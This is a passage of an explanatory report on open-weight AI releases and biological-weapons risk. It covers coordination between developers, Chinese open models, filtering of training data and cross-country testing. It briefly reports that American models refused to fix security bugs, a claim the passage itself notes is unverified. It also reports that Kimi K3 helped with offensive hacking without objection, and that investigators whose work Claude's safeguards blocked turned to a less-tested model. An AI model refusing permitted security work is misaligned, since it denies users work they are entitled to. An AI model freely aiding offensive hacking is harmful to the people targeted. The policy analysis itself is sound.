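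Alexander acknowledged that the main weakness of this argument is that biological attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that a very large attack might become possible before any small one happens. He thought AI would probably make attacks more frequent as well as more deadly, and that hacking would alarm governments in any case. But a ban after a small attack would not remove the models people had already downloaded. The warning would help only if it came before developers had published a model capable of contributing to the large attack.

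### Where users go when one developer holds back

When Claude's safeguards blocked Hugging Face's investigators, they instead used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model whose developer, Z.ai, had published much less safety evidence. CAISI noted that Z.ai had reported no results of its own for the model's safeguards, hacking ability or resistance to attackers who try to take over an AI agent. If American developers withheld their open models, many other customers would probably switch to Chinese models too.

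Sacks made a commercial version of this argument. He saw no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle easily. He cited a claim that Kimi K3 had fixed 15 critical security bugs that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused to work on. SiliconANGLE points out that the claim came from one developer who had used the model, not from a recognised test.

Some Chinese models get outside testing before their weights are public. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) examined Kimi K3 while it was still available only as a hosted service. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the model helped with offensive hacking without objection. The assessment focused on hacking, so it does not show how much help Kimi K3 gives with biological weapons.

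Hedlin argued that an American withdrawal would worsen the safety risks, because Chinese open models would spread further in other countries. Closed American models could not fully replace open ones, since many customers want to modify a model or keep their data on their own systems. He proposed that the US government promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open models meet set standards of performance and safety. He also suggested that the leading closed laboratories sell American open-weight developers the right to train on the closed models' outputs.

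When customers switch to less careful developers, though, biological risk increases mostly indirectly. Those developers gain revenue and influence, more people adapt and republish their models, and careful developers have less say in what the industry regards as normal. A bank that moves from an American model to GLM-5.2 does not itself bring an attack closer. An attacker will choose the most helpful model available. If an American developer publishes a model without dangerous virology knowledge, legitimate customers may prefer it, but the attacker can still download an unfiltered one.

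Safer American models could also help indirectly. Hedlin suggested that the United States share with China methods for removing dangerous abilities from models, much as it once shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union. If Chinese developers adopted those methods, the models available to attackers would be less dangerous.

### What coordination would change

A developer acting alone can delay access only until another developer releases a comparable model. In the worked example, an agreement that prevented such releases for three years would avoid 3,000 expected deaths, nine times as many as a four-month delay. But the agreement would have to include every developer able to build such a model, because any one left out could end the delay by publishing its own.

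Few developers currently have open models near the frontier, which makes an agreement easier to imagine. But most of them are Chinese, with commercial reasons to publish and public encouragement from Xi Jinping. An American proposal that asked only Chinese companies to give something up would be unlikely to succeed. Hedlin argues that the two governments could agree more easily if both countries had leading open models, because each would be accepting comparable limits. Otherwise, China could see the proposal as an attempt to hold back its AI industry.

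Under an agreement, developers could still release the weights of some capable models, provided they all removed the same narrow set of dangerous biology from their training data and ran similar worst-case tests. Users would keep most of the benefits of open models, and no developer would lose customers by being the only one to filter. Özcan and colleagues want shared standards of this kind to replace each company's private judgement about what is safe to publish.

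The programmer antirez, replying to Amodei, also favoured leaving some branches of science out of open models once AI becomes dangerous enough in fields like biology. He thought leaks were more dangerous than releases, because a single employee could copy a closed model that its developer had never prepared for the public. No theft of a leading model's weights has been publicly confirmed, but the risk of one limits what any agreement to keep models closed could achieve. It also gives developers of closed models a reason to filter their training data.

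Governments could check compliance with a filtering agreement more easily than with an agreement about secret models, because each could test the other country's published weights, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2. Models would still need testing before release, but a developer that broke its promise would risk other countries finding out before its next release.
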